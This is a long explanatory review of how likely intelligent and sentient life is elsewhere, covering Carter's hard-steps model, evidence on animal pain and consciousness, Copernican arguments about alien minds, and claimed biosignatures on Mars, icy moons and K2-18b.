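The chance of completing all $n$ steps within a time $t$ therefore grows as $t^n$. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to produce intelligence.

On planets where all $n$ hard steps happen within the habitable span $T$, the timing of the steps doesn't depend on their rates. Every set of dates in the right order is equally likely, as if someone had scattered $n$ points at random along $T$ and numbered them from left to right. On average, step $r$ falls at $rT/(n+1)$. A step a million times harder than its neighbours takes no longer on average, since all of them had to fit into the same span. Even spacing is therefore a sign of hard steps, but it can't be used to estimate how hard they were.

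The average gap between steps also equals the average time left after the last one, so we can use the time left to estimate $n$. With a span of 5.3 billion years and 0.9 billion left, $5.3/(n+1) = 0.9$, so $n$ is about 5. Carter originally thought Earth had about five billion years left, which suggested only one or two hard steps. He raised the number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The more recent estimate of 1.8 billion years left would lower it to two or three.

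Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, surveyed the published lists of candidates and picked out the five most popular. Here they are next to the average dates from a five-step model that starts with the first oceans:

| Candidate step | Average date in the model, billions of years ago | Approximate date from the evidence, billions of years ago |
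|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.5 | 3.5 to 4.2 or earlier |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 2.6 | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| Animals | 0.9 | 0.6 or earlier |
| Humans | 0 | 0 |

The match looks good, but it isn't a demanding test. In the model, the date of each step typically varies by 0.7 to 1 billion years from one planet to another. The dates of events on Earth are uncertain too. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* lists estimates for the last common ancestor of eukaryotes that differ by more than a billion years. People also chose the candidate steps knowing roughly when they happened.

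### Estimating how hard the steps were

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose the steps and estimated their rates. They considered up to four steps: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each step, they initially treated every order of magnitude of the average waiting time as equally likely, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to $10^{10}$ billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the steps on Earth, correcting for the fact that observers can only see histories in which every step happened in time for them to exist.

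The table gives the probability, before and after this update, that a planet like Earth has better than the stated chance of completing all the steps. It dates the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago.

| Steps included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in $10^{12}$ | Better than 1 in $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
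| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

There is an 89% probability that the chance of all four steps (life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence) is below 1 in $10^{24}$, in which case humanity is probably the only intelligent species in the observable universe. Sentient animals may not need intelligence, but leaving it out raises the odds only a little. The probability that the other three steps together have a better than 1 in 100 chance is still about 0.6%.

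These figures depend heavily on the longest average wait the team allowed for each step. The dates rule out fast steps, since something that usually takes a million years would not have taken a billion. But they fit an average wait of ten billion years about as well as one of ten billion billion years, so most of the remaining probability falls on the long waits that the prior weighted most heavily. In the three-step version, capping the average waits at 40 billion years would leave a 10% probability that Earth-like planets have a better than 1 in 10 chance of developing intelligence. A cap of about 6 billion years would raise that probability to 50%.

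Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such caps far too strict, because a step might need many rare changes to coincide. This is a good argument for the origin of life, because natural selection had not yet begun to preserve partial successes. It is weaker for intelligence, which may have evolved through many small improvements, each useful in itself. The dates alone suggest only that several steps were probably not fast and that some could have been almost impossibly slow.

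According to the team, finding a second independent instance of a step would overturn their result for that step. Multicellular life in general has evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be a very hard step. The conclusion would also reverse under a different rule for reasoning from one's own existence, one that favours hypotheses with more observers. Evidence that eukaryotes existed 3 billion years ago would not be enough to overturn the result.

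### Environmental windows

Carter's argument works only if the time intelligence takes to evolve is unrelated to the Sun's lifetime and nothing else delays its evolution. Mills and colleagues reject this. They propose that there may be no hard steps, and that humans evolved late because Earth was unfit for them until recently.

Their main example is oxygen. The air had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. It then held probably between 1% and 10% of today's level, and settled near the modern level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. Humans could not have survived during roughly the first 91% of Earth's history. If intelligent life became possible 400 million years ago and stays possible for another 900 million, people appeared in the first third of that window,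 which is no reason to suspect a hard step.

Oxygen explains less about the earlier steps. Eukaryotic cells needed at most 0.4% of today's oxygen level, which the air may have reached hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. The same could be true of animals, though their minimum requirement is still in dispute. Photosynthesis produced the oxygen, so Mills and colleagues suggest that it could not evolve until something else changed. They propose that the seas perhaps had to cool below about 70 °C, but many climate models suggest the seas were never that hot at the time.

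Carter had already considered the oxygen objection. He thought the late rise of oxygen was hard to explain by astrophysics alone and was probably caused by living things, so the delay might itself reflect a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that, in models of Earth's chemistry, oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis existed. They concede that if the rise was itself unlikely, a geological version of the hard-steps model would remain viable. Their account also doesn't explain why a planet's chemistry should take about as long to mature as its star takes to make the planet uninhabitable.

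Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the idea. They assumed that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen was high enough, about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made fast rates more plausible, but they still found a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence is below 1 in $10^{12}$. The test used the same very wide prior, so it shows only that windows don't rule out hard steps, and Mills and colleagues never claimed that they do.

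The other support for hard steps is that each of the five candidates seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer three explanations that don't involve bad odds:

- Other instances died out and left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants and algae did so. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, the event would look unique.
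- The first organisms to take a step filled the niche and shut out later attempts. Humans may have done this to other human species, such as Neanderthals.
- The step destroyed the conditions it needed. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and its own photosynthesis later put an end to that.

All three are plausible. They mean that we can't treat a step's happening only once as evidence that it was difficult, but they don't show that any particular step was likely.

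### Observations that would separate the two views

Planets around other stars offer the clearest test. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life will be rare even on planets that closely resemble Earth. If life starts easily but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard, astronomers should find many planets with life like that of the early Earth and very few with oxygen-rich air. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common, and older planets should have more of it. Finding oxygen would not show whether eukaryotes, animals or intelligence are hard to evolve, though. Signs of technology would be evidence about intelligence, and the model by Mills and colleagues predicts that they will be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets.

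Small, dim stars called red dwarfs provide another test of the hard-steps model. They can last about a trillion years, and the chance of completing hard steps grows steeply with time, so most intelligent life should orbit them if their planets are as habitable as Earth. Because humans orbit a different kind of star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. Evidence that these planets are nearly as suitable as Earth would cast serious doubt on the model.

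When an environmental barrier lifts, several lineages should make the same advance soon afterwards, whereas a hard step should usually happen in one lineage after a long and irregular delay. Fossils of complex cells that arose separately from the ancestors of modern eukaryotes would support Mills and colleagues' view, as would better measurements of ancient oxygen showing that animals appeared as soon as there was enough for them. If there was already enough oxygen a billion years before animals appeared, and it stayed that way, a lack of oxygen can't explain the delay.

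## How likely living things are to become sentient

A planet could have many animals, none of which feel anything. How likely that is depends on how easily evolution produces sentience once it has produced moving bodies and something to control them. Biologists can study this only in Earth's animals, and even there they can't observe feelings directly. Many animals have nociception, meaning their nerves detect damage and trigger a response, but this can happen as a reflex, without any pain.

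The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares research on the subject to the early study of gold, when people recognised the metal by its shine and softness because nobody knew about its atoms. Researchers similarly look for markers of consciousness, which are behaviours or brain features that count as evidence for it but don't prove it. Consciousness here means having any experience at all. It is slightly broader than sentience, since a being might see colours without ever feeling good or bad.

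### Markers in three groups of animals

Researchers disagree about which markers matter because they disagree about what consciousness is. Those who think it consists of sharing information across the brain look for working memory and attention. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the brain's physical structure, doubt that an animal's abilities reliably show whether it is conscious.

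Researchers agree more widely that flexible learning is some evidence of sentience and that the simplest conditioning is not. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for four abilities together: learning about new combinations of sights, sounds and smells, building long chains of associations, connecting events separated by a gap in time, and relearning whether something is good or bad. They think three groups probably have all four: vertebrates, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and arthropods (insects, spiders and crustaceans). Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt arrived at the same three groups by looking for complex learning and for brains in which maps from several senses converge. Both tests favour active animals with large brains, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

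The table gives examples of animals that show common markers of pain. Most come from the encyclopedia's companion survey, *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*, and some of the arthropod examples come from *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*.

| Marker | Vertebrates | Cephalopods | Arthropods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids places or objects connected with harm | Pike | Octopuses | Honeybees, cockroaches |
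| Rubs or grooms an injury | Trout, goldfish, zebrafish | Octopuses, cuttlefish | Bees, shore crabs |
| Does so less after a painkiller or anaesthetic | Trout, goldfish, zebrafish | Cuttlefish | Not shore crabs given morphine |
| Weighs harm against other needs | Reptiles | Octopuses hunting prey that carries stinging anemones | Bumblebees, hermit crabs |

Birds have no mammalian-style cerebral cortex, but another part of their brain seems to do similar work. This weakens the argument, made by some biologists, that fish can't feel pain because they have no cortex. Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report what they had seen by moving their heads, but only after a delay and a second cue that told them which movement to make, so the crows had to remember the sight before they knew how to respond. One brain region held the memory and made it available for action, as the cortex does for conscious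 sights according to some theories of human consciousness. This is evidence of awareness rather than of pain or pleasure.

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees will put up with heat to get better food. Each bee chose among four feeders with coloured markers. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. The bees first fed with all four feeders at room temperature, and then the team heated the two that always held 40% to 55 °C. When the cool feeders also held 40%, the heated pair's share of visits fell from 50% to 30%. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often the bees accepted the heat.

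The bees also learned to land less often on feeders they didn't use, which suggests that they chose by remembered colours or positions and didn't just react to the heat. So the decision probably happened in the brain. The evidence is fairly weak, because chance alone would produce a trade-off this large about 4% of the time. Gibbons and colleagues consider the result consistent with pain but not proof of it, and an unfeeling robot could follow the same rule.

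In a 2021 experiment, Robyn Crook let octopuses choose between two chambers, then injected acid into an arm of some of them and put those octopuses in the chamber they had preferred. They later avoided that chamber. They also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, while octopuses injected with harmless salt water instead of acid did not, which suggests that the anaesthetic relieved pain. But *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) reports a criticism that no acid-injected group was given salt water in place of the anaesthetic. Without that comparison, the experiment can't rule out another reason for the preference, such as the acid wearing off.

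Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, ran a more direct test, with six animals in each treatment group. Cuttlefish groomed an arm injected with acid but stopped when they also received the anaesthetic lidocaine. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, ran the same kind of test with morphine and found that crabs rubbed an acid-injected leg, and sometimes shed it, with or without the drug. Morphine may not work as a painkiller in crabs, so this result is weak evidence either way.

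*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) argues more generally against pain in octopuses. An octopus that has lost one of the brain regions involved in learning to avoid harm still swims away from harm, and can still learn from electric shocks paired with things it sees. So if octopuses feel pain, several regions would each have to generate it on their own, and according to the paper, their circuits are unsuited to that. This counts against a single pain centre in the octopus, but less against pain that depends on many regions and survives the loss of one.

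More than 500 scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in the weeks after its launch in 2024. They agreed that there is "strong scientific support" for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates, cephalopods, insects and crustaceans such as crabs. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau thinks the declaration overstates the support even for mammals and birds.

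Animals without the markers are even harder to judge. According to *Can a marker approach exclude?*, some researchers conclude that these animals probably aren't conscious, while others think the absence of markers doesn't support any conclusion. If very simple animals can feel, another planet could have sentient life without having anything as complex as an octopus.

### One origin or several

Vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods descend from a worm-like animal that lived more than 520 million years ago. If it could not feel, and some members of all three groups can, sentience evolved at least three times. If it could already feel, all three may have inherited sentience from it. The philosopher Michael Trestman, in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of Consciousness in Animals*, collects seven scenarios from the literature:

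| Where consciousness began | Roughly when | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with language | Under 1 million years ago | 1 |
| Early mammals and early birds, separately | 320 million years ago | 2 |
| Common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles | 320 million years ago | 1 |
| First vertebrates | 520 million years ago | 1 |
| Vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, separately | 440 to 540 million years ago | 3 |
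| First animals with simple nerve nets | Over 600 million years ago | 1 |
| Single cells | Over 1 billion years ago | 1 |

The number of times consciousness evolved on Earth is a poor measure of how easily it evolves. It would have evolved once if only humans are conscious, which would make it about as rare as language, but also once if every cell is conscious, which would make it as common as life.

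As with a second origin of life, a separate origin of sentience outside our own ancestry, such as in octopuses or insects, would be much better evidence that living things are likely to become sentient than the origin in our own line, because people could exist whether or not those animals had become sentient.

Suppose that each group of large-brained, active animals has the same fixed chance of becoming sentient. The probability that cephalopods and arthropods both did so independently is 1 in 10,000 if that chance is 1 in 100, and 1 in 4 if it is 1 in 2. Two confirmed independent origins would therefore favour the higher chance by 2,500 to 1. If both groups inherited sentience from their wormlike common ancestor, their sentience provides no further evidence about the chance.

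Nobody knows which of these happened. The biologist Louis Irwin thinks several origins are most likely, while the Stanford Encyclopedia leaves the question open. There may be no exact number of origins. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that if experience is a physical process, it must have arisen gradually, like the nervous systems behind it. The worm could then have had some of the ingredients of experience, which its descendants developed in different ways.

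Even three separate origins of sentience would be weak evidence about other planets, because all three groups inherited the same kind of nerve cell from a common ancestor. These origins could show that sentience evolves readily in animals with nervous systems like Earth's, but not that nervous systems evolve readily. Plants and fungi also grow large and pass signals between their cells, but never evolved neurons. The three groups also evolved on the same planet, and Djorgovski (2025) suspects in *Imagining the Alien* that this shared environment explains much of why unrelated species on Earth evolve similar features.

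William James made an argument in 1890 that depends less on how species on Earth are related. Pains generally come from things that harm the body, such as burns, and pleasures from things that benefit it. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, this match would be a strange coincidence. If they do, natural selection could have shaped them, and it could do the same wherever animals have to find food and avoid danger. But biologists don't agree on what consciousness is for, and animals elsewhere might evolve to do these things without being conscious.

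### Would intelligent aliens be conscious?

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, try to avoid relying on any theory of consciousness. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. These terms describe only what it does, so they leave open whether it feels anything. The argument runs as follows:

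1. Behaviourally sophisticated beings have evolved, or will evolve, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
2. Humans are conscious. If almost none of the others were, humans would be inexplicably lucky.
3. Without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we are not special in this way, just as astronomers since Copernicus have assumed that Earth has no special place in the universe.
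4. If some of these beings are not conscious, we should expect a striking difference between them and the ones that are, such as an inability to learn flexibly.
5. So we should assume that a behaviourally sophisticated alien is conscious unless we have a specific reason to doubt it.

A chatbot writes like a conscious person largely because its makers trained it to match human text, so its words are poor evidence of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't expect this problem with alien probes, because their makers would want them to explore space and repair themselves rather than to resemble anyone.

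They also extend the argument to animals, saying that if we think a kind of animal on Earth is conscious, we should assume that similarly complex animals elsewhere are too. This extension matters more for estimating the amount of sentient life, because worlds with animals probably far outnumber worlds with civilisations.

The first premise is open to doubt. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider a thousand origins, or about one per billion galaxies, plausibly far too low an estimate. But they cite two papers on how common intelligent life is, and in one of them Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded from the timing of events on Earth that it is probably very rare. If there were only two other sophisticated species, it would not be a remarkable coincidence for ours to be the only conscious one.

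It's also unclear how much we can learn from a single case. Suppose the share of sophisticated species that are conscious seems equally likely at first to be anything from none to all, and humans count as a random draw from those species. Finding that humans are conscious then lowers the probability that fewer than a fifth are conscious from 20% to 4%, but still leaves a 25% chance that fewer than half are. One case is therefore decent evidence that consciousness isn't very rare among such species, but not that nearly all of them have it. Schwitzgebel and Pober need the fourth step for that stronger conclusion.

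If we instead treat humans as a draw from conscious species only, the finding changes nothing, because every species in that group is conscious by definition. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can define observers by their behaviour, so an unconscious species with telescopes would also count. The argument then works, but critics can reject this definition because an unconscious species would have no experience to reason from, even if it wrote papers about its own consciousness.

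Schwitzgebel and Pober also admit that the principle fails for many comparison groups. Humans are special among things that contain carbon, for example, because lumps of coal aren't conscious. They therefore apply it only to striking properties, and only when we have no independent reason to think the group's other members differ from us in that property. With these sensible limits, the principle is a starting assumption that a good theory of consciousness could overturn.

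### Does consciousness need Earth's materials?

Pober and Schwitzgebel's 2026 working paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, builds on this argument. It starts from the same thousand species. Its other two premises are that these species are made of substantially different materials and that some of those made of different materials are conscious. If so, consciousness doesn't require the materials found in life on Earth.

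The second premise has some support from chemistry. Proteins on Earth use 20 amino acids, and a partial search found thousands of alternative sets with a similarly useful range of sizes and reactions to water. In sulphuric acid, which is found in the clouds of Venus, silicon could play a much larger part in living chemistry than it does in water. But "substantially different" is a weak requirement here, since a different set of amino acids would meet it. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that life with silicon instead of carbon as the backbone of its molecules is almost certainly impossible.

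To support the third premise, Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that humans would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of sophisticated species were, but less so if 20% were. They therefore assume that at least 200 of the thousand species are conscious, and doubt that all 200 would share our chemistry. This is the weakest part of the argument, because if consciousness did depend on our chemistry, it would be no coincidence that all 200 shared it. They answer that we have no reason to think our chemistry is special, but this is another appeal to mediocrity, not independent evidence.

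The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block are more doubtful that other materials could support consciousness. They criticise a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time, each chip doing exactly the same job as the neuron it replaces. The person would keep reporting the same experiences, which suggests that the chips can support consciousness. The critics reply that no chip could do exactly the same job, because neurons respond to blood flow, to many different chemicals and to gases that pass straight through their membranes, and tiny differences in timing can have large effects.

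Pober and Schwitzgebel agree but point out that this objection concerns humanlike consciousness. An alien could have a very different kind. Block goes further and argues that similarity to humans, at the right level of detail, is the only sufficient ground for thinking that another being is conscious. If that is right, we can't say much about whether aliens are conscious until we know how their bodies work.

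Godfrey-Smith (2024) takes a less restrictive biological view in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*. He ties experience to nervous systems with certain network interactions and large-scale patterns of activity, but doesn't require a brain laid out like a vertebrate's. On this view, an alien with something like a nervous system might well have experiences. Machines are a harder case, and even Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about them. Pober would assume that current computer chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is more open to the possibility. So we can't assume machines that outlast their makers and spread between stars would feel anything.

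### A range for living worlds

We can't derive a probability from these arguments, but we can work out what different assumptions would imply. The values below are illustrative, and each row applies only to worlds that meet the condition in the row above.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living worlds that develop complex life | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Those that develop active animals with something like a nervous system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
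| Those where at least one group of animals becomes sentient | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 |
| **Living worlds that ever have sentient animals** | **1 in 10 billion** | **1 in 2,000** | **About 1 in 4** |

The low value for complex life allows for a hard step, though the true figure could be far lower if the step is very hard. The low value for active animals is based on plants and fungi, which never evolved nervous systems. For the last step, 1 in 100 fits the view that sentience needs some unusual feature of mammal or bird brains, while 9 in 10 fits the view that it evolved independently in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods.

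The chance that a world with complex life develops sentient animals ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 45%. Most of the overall range comes from uncertainty about complex life, so settling whether insects feel pain would narrow the range only a little. The share of living worlds that have sentient animals at any one time would be smaller than the share that ever develop them, since Earth had life for roughly 3 billion years before it had animals.

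The number of worlds with sentient animals also depends on how often life starts. In one version of Totani's RNA model, life starts on about 250,000 worlds in the affectable universe. Of those, about 56,000 would have sentient animals at some point under the high assumptions, about 125 under the middle ones, and almost certainly none under the low ones. But if each of the 20 billion galaxies in that region had a million worlds with life, even the low assumptions would give two million worlds with sentient animals.

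## Searches for life in the solar system and on planets of other stars

Researchers have not been able to determine from chemistry or Earth's history how often life starts. Finding life on another world would help far more, if that life began independently of life on Earth. Several teams have reported possible signs of life, but nobody has confirmed any of them.

### How to test a claimed sign of life

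A biosignature is a measurable feature that life would produce and that non-living processes would be unlikely to produce. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, set out five questions from a report that astrobiologists wrote as a community standard:

1. Is the signal real, or could it be noise or a fault in the instrument or the analysis?
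2. Does it come from the claimed substance, or from something else that looks the same?
3. Could non-living processes have produced it?
4. Would life be likely to produce it in that environment?
5. Does any independent evidence point to life?

The answer to the third question limits how much a biosignature can show. Suppose lifeless chemistry would leave a certain pattern in one rock in 20. By Bayes' rule, finding the pattern can then multiply the odds of life by at most 20, even if microbes always leave it. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against life should still put them at 50 to 1 against or worse. Nobody knows this rate for another planet, because chemists have explored only a little of the chemistry possible on lifeless planets.

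In 1996 a team reported possible fossil microbes in the Martian meteorite ALH 84001, but other researchers then found that non-living processes could produce the same features. In 2020 astronomers reported phosphine, a possible sign of life, in the atmosphere of Venus, and much of the debate was about whether the gas was there at all.

### Viking and Cheyava Falls

NASA's two Viking landers looked for living microbes on Mars in 1976. In one experiment, they dripped nutrients containing radioactive carbon onto soil. Radioactive gas came off quickly, as if something had eaten the nutrients, but not when the landers had first heated the soil to 160 °C. A second dose of nutrients produced no new burst of gas, although living microbes should have kept eating. Another instrument heated soil to look for organic molecules and found none that scientists accepted as Martian. Most researchers concluded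 that reactive chemicals in the soil had broken down the nutrients.

In 2008 another lander found perchlorate salts in Martian soil. When heated, these salts destroy organic molecules, so Viking's failure to find any is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Farkas (2026), in *Perseverance Finds Complex Organic Compounds in Strange Mars Rocks*, mentions a hypothesis that the landers found life and destroyed it. Perchlorate helps explain the missing organic molecules, but it doesn't explain why living microbes would not respond to a second dose of nutrients.

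The best candidate for evidence of life from Mars today is a rock called Cheyava Falls. NASA's Perseverance rover drilled it in 2024 in Jezero crater, which is 45 kilometres wide and once held a lake fed by two river valleys (Tognetti, 2026, *Ancient Martian River Channel Yields Complex Organics*). Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) describes the rock as a mudstone with organic carbon and small mineral "leopard spots". The rover's instruments found iron and phosphorus in the dark rims of the spots and iron and sulphur in their centres. The minerals are probably vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide. On Earth, microbes in mud can produce both minerals when they get energy by reacting organic matter with rust-like iron and sulphate.

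The rover team published these results in September 2025 as a potential biosignature. The evidence that the organic carbon is there has since improved. *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) reports hundreds of detections in two mudstones, the most robust in the crater so far. *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the rover found macromolecular carbon, large networks of linked carbon atoms. These findings do little to show where the carbon came from, because meteorites contain macromolecular carbon too.

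It is still unclear whether the spots could have formed without life. Iron minerals alone are weak evidence of life. *Multi-technique characterization of iron reduction by an Antarctic Shewanella*, a study of a bacterium that gets energy from iron, notes that the minerals such microbes produce can also form without them, although their shape and composition sometimes reveal a biological origin. Organic matter can also react with iron at fairly low temperatures without microbes. The sulphide is harder to explain without life, because turning sulphate into sulphide would then normally take temperatures above about 150 °C, and the rover team saw no sign that the rock had been that hot. The sulphide could still have come from elsewhere, or from a slow reaction that nobody has yet reproduced in a laboratory.

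Laboratories on Earth could examine the spots under powerful microscopes and measure their sulphur isotopes, since microbes tend to use the lighter ones. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reports that only returned samples can settle whether the organic molecules came from life. The drilled core is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress stopped funding NASA's existing programme to fetch the rover's samples. China plans to launch a sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028, but it isn't meant to collect Perseverance's tubes.

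### Would Martian life be related to ours?

Asteroid impacts throw rocks off Mars, and some of them reach Earth. Collectors have found hundreds. Scientists can identify them because gas trapped in some of them matches the Martian air that Viking measured. Magnetic measurements suggest that the inside of one, ALH 84001, never got hotter than about 40 °C on its way to Earth, so the heat wouldn't have killed any microbes inside it. Most of these rocks drift through space for millions of years, but a few arrive much sooner. Rocks can also travel from Earth to Mars, although Earth's stronger gravity and thicker air make this harder. Most of the exchange happened in the planets' first billion years, when large impacts were common and Mars had liquid water.

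Martian life could be an ancestor of life on Earth, a descendant of it, or unrelated. If life almost never starts, life on both planets would probably mean that a rock had carried it from one to the other. If the chance of such a transfer were 10%, finding Martian life of unknown ancestry would favour the view that life starts easily by at most 10 to 1. That limit would not apply if biologists could show that Martian life began separately.

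Living microbes would make this fairly easy to test, because biologists could read their genes:

- If Martian microbes fitted neatly among modern species on Earth, they would probably be recent arrivals, perhaps on a spacecraft, which is why space agencies clean their landers.
- If they used the same genetic code but had branched off near or before the last common ancestor of known life, an ancient transfer would be the best explanation.
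- If they used a different genetic molecule, or built proteins from right-handed amino acids, they would almost certainly have begun separately.

Left-handed amino acids would prove little, since a separate origin might have had an even chance of settling on the same form.

If Martian life is extinct, it may be impossible to test whether it was related to ours. DNA breaks down within a few million years, and the Jezero mudstones are more than three billion years old. A returned core could show that Mars had life, but this would be limited evidence of how easily life starts if we couldn't tell whether that life was related to ours.

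### Enceladus and Europa

Any life on the icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn is more likely than life on Mars to have begun separately from life on Earth, because rocks from Earth reach those moons much less often. Saturn's moon Enceladus has an ocean under its ice and sprays water from it into space. NASA's Cassini spacecraft flew through the spray and found salts, organic molecules, phosphate, carbon dioxide, methane and hydrogen. The hydrogen probably comes from hot water reacting with rock on the sea floor, and some microbes on Earth get energy by combining hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane. Enceladus therefore has ingredients for life and a source of energy, but rock and water can also make methane without life.

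Scientists know less about Jupiter's moon Europa. Magnetic measurements point to a salty ocean under the ice. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) has found carbon dioxide concentrated in a region where material from the ocean may have reached the surface. NASA's Europa Clipper is due to arrive in 2030 and make dozens of close passes. It will mainly study whether the ocean is habitable. One of its instruments will analyse individual ice grains as they hit a detector.

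*Biosignatures Of Resilient Spores Could Be Detected In Ice Grains* (Cowing, 2026) reports a laboratory test of whether such an instrument could recognise microbes. The researchers used a laser to imitate ice grains hitting the instrument at 4 to 6 kilometres per second, the speeds relevant to Europa Clipper. They could detect both ordinary cells of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* and its spores, a tough, dormant form, and could tell them apart.

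One of the samples held two billion spores per millilitre, which is equivalent to a single spore in an ice grain a hundredth of a millimetre across. Surface seawater on Earth has roughly a million microbes per millilitre. If Europa's ocean had as many and its grains were simply frozen seawater, about one grain of that size in 2,000 would contain a microbe. An ocean without sunlight might have far fewer, so finding none in a few thousand grains would be weak evidence that the ocean is lifeless. The European Space Agency is planning a mission in the 2040s to Enceladus, where the spray could provide fresher samples.

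### Dimethyl sulphide on K2-18b

The best-known claim of possible signs of life outside the solar system concerns K2-18b, a planet 124 light-years away with 8.6 times Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius. It receives about as much light from its star as Earth does from the Sun. It may be a "hycean" world, with an ocean under a thin hydrogen atmosphere, or it may have a deep layer of gas and no ocean. When the planet crosses in front of its star, some starlight passes through its atmosphere. Each gas blocks particular wavelengths, so the planet looks slightly larger at those wavelengths.

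In 2023 a team led by the Cambridge astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan used JWST to find methane and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b, along with a hint of dimethyl sulphide (DMS). On Earth, DMS comes mostly from marine organisms such as plankton. In 2025 the team reported stronger evidence for DMS or a related gas, dimethyl disulphide, from mid-infrared observations of the planet passing once in front of its star.

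The team put the strength of this evidence at about three sigma, well short of the five sigma that physicists usually require for a discovery. In the underlying calculation, the data were about 20 times as probable with one or both gases as without them. That does not make the odds 20 to 1 in favour of life, or even of DMS, because the simpler model allowed only a few other gases. An unlisted gas or an instrument fault could explain the same data.

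Stevenson and colleagues examined the instrument, which spreads the light across rows of pixels that astronomers average in groups to reduce noise. Measurements from neighbouring single rows differed by an average of 663 parts per million, while the disputed features are only about 250 parts per million in size. Groups of five rows or fewer, or with an odd number of rows, could create false features. The original groups ranged from 5 to 12 rows. When Stevenson's team used eight rows per group and varied the starting point, 87.5% of their fits favoured neither gas. They also point out that the mid-infrared features are much larger than the more reliable near-infrared ones, a mismatch that *The atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2026) calls "striking".

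Madhusudhan's group has since replied with *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026). If the instrument were creating the features, all ten planets should show similar ones, and if the features were random noise, no planets should match. K2-18b's spectrum resembled those of TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c, two planets of similar size and fairly similar temperature, but not those of the seven hot or giant planets. The test is sensible, but its result is modest. Random spectra would match K2-18b's as closely about 2% of the time for one planet and 3% for the other, and a match as close as the one between those two planets would arise by chance 10% of the time.

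A flat line with no features also fits the original versions of K2-18b's spectrum, but it doesn't fit three versions that another team made from the same data. So the signal could be real, but it depends too much on how astronomers process one observation.

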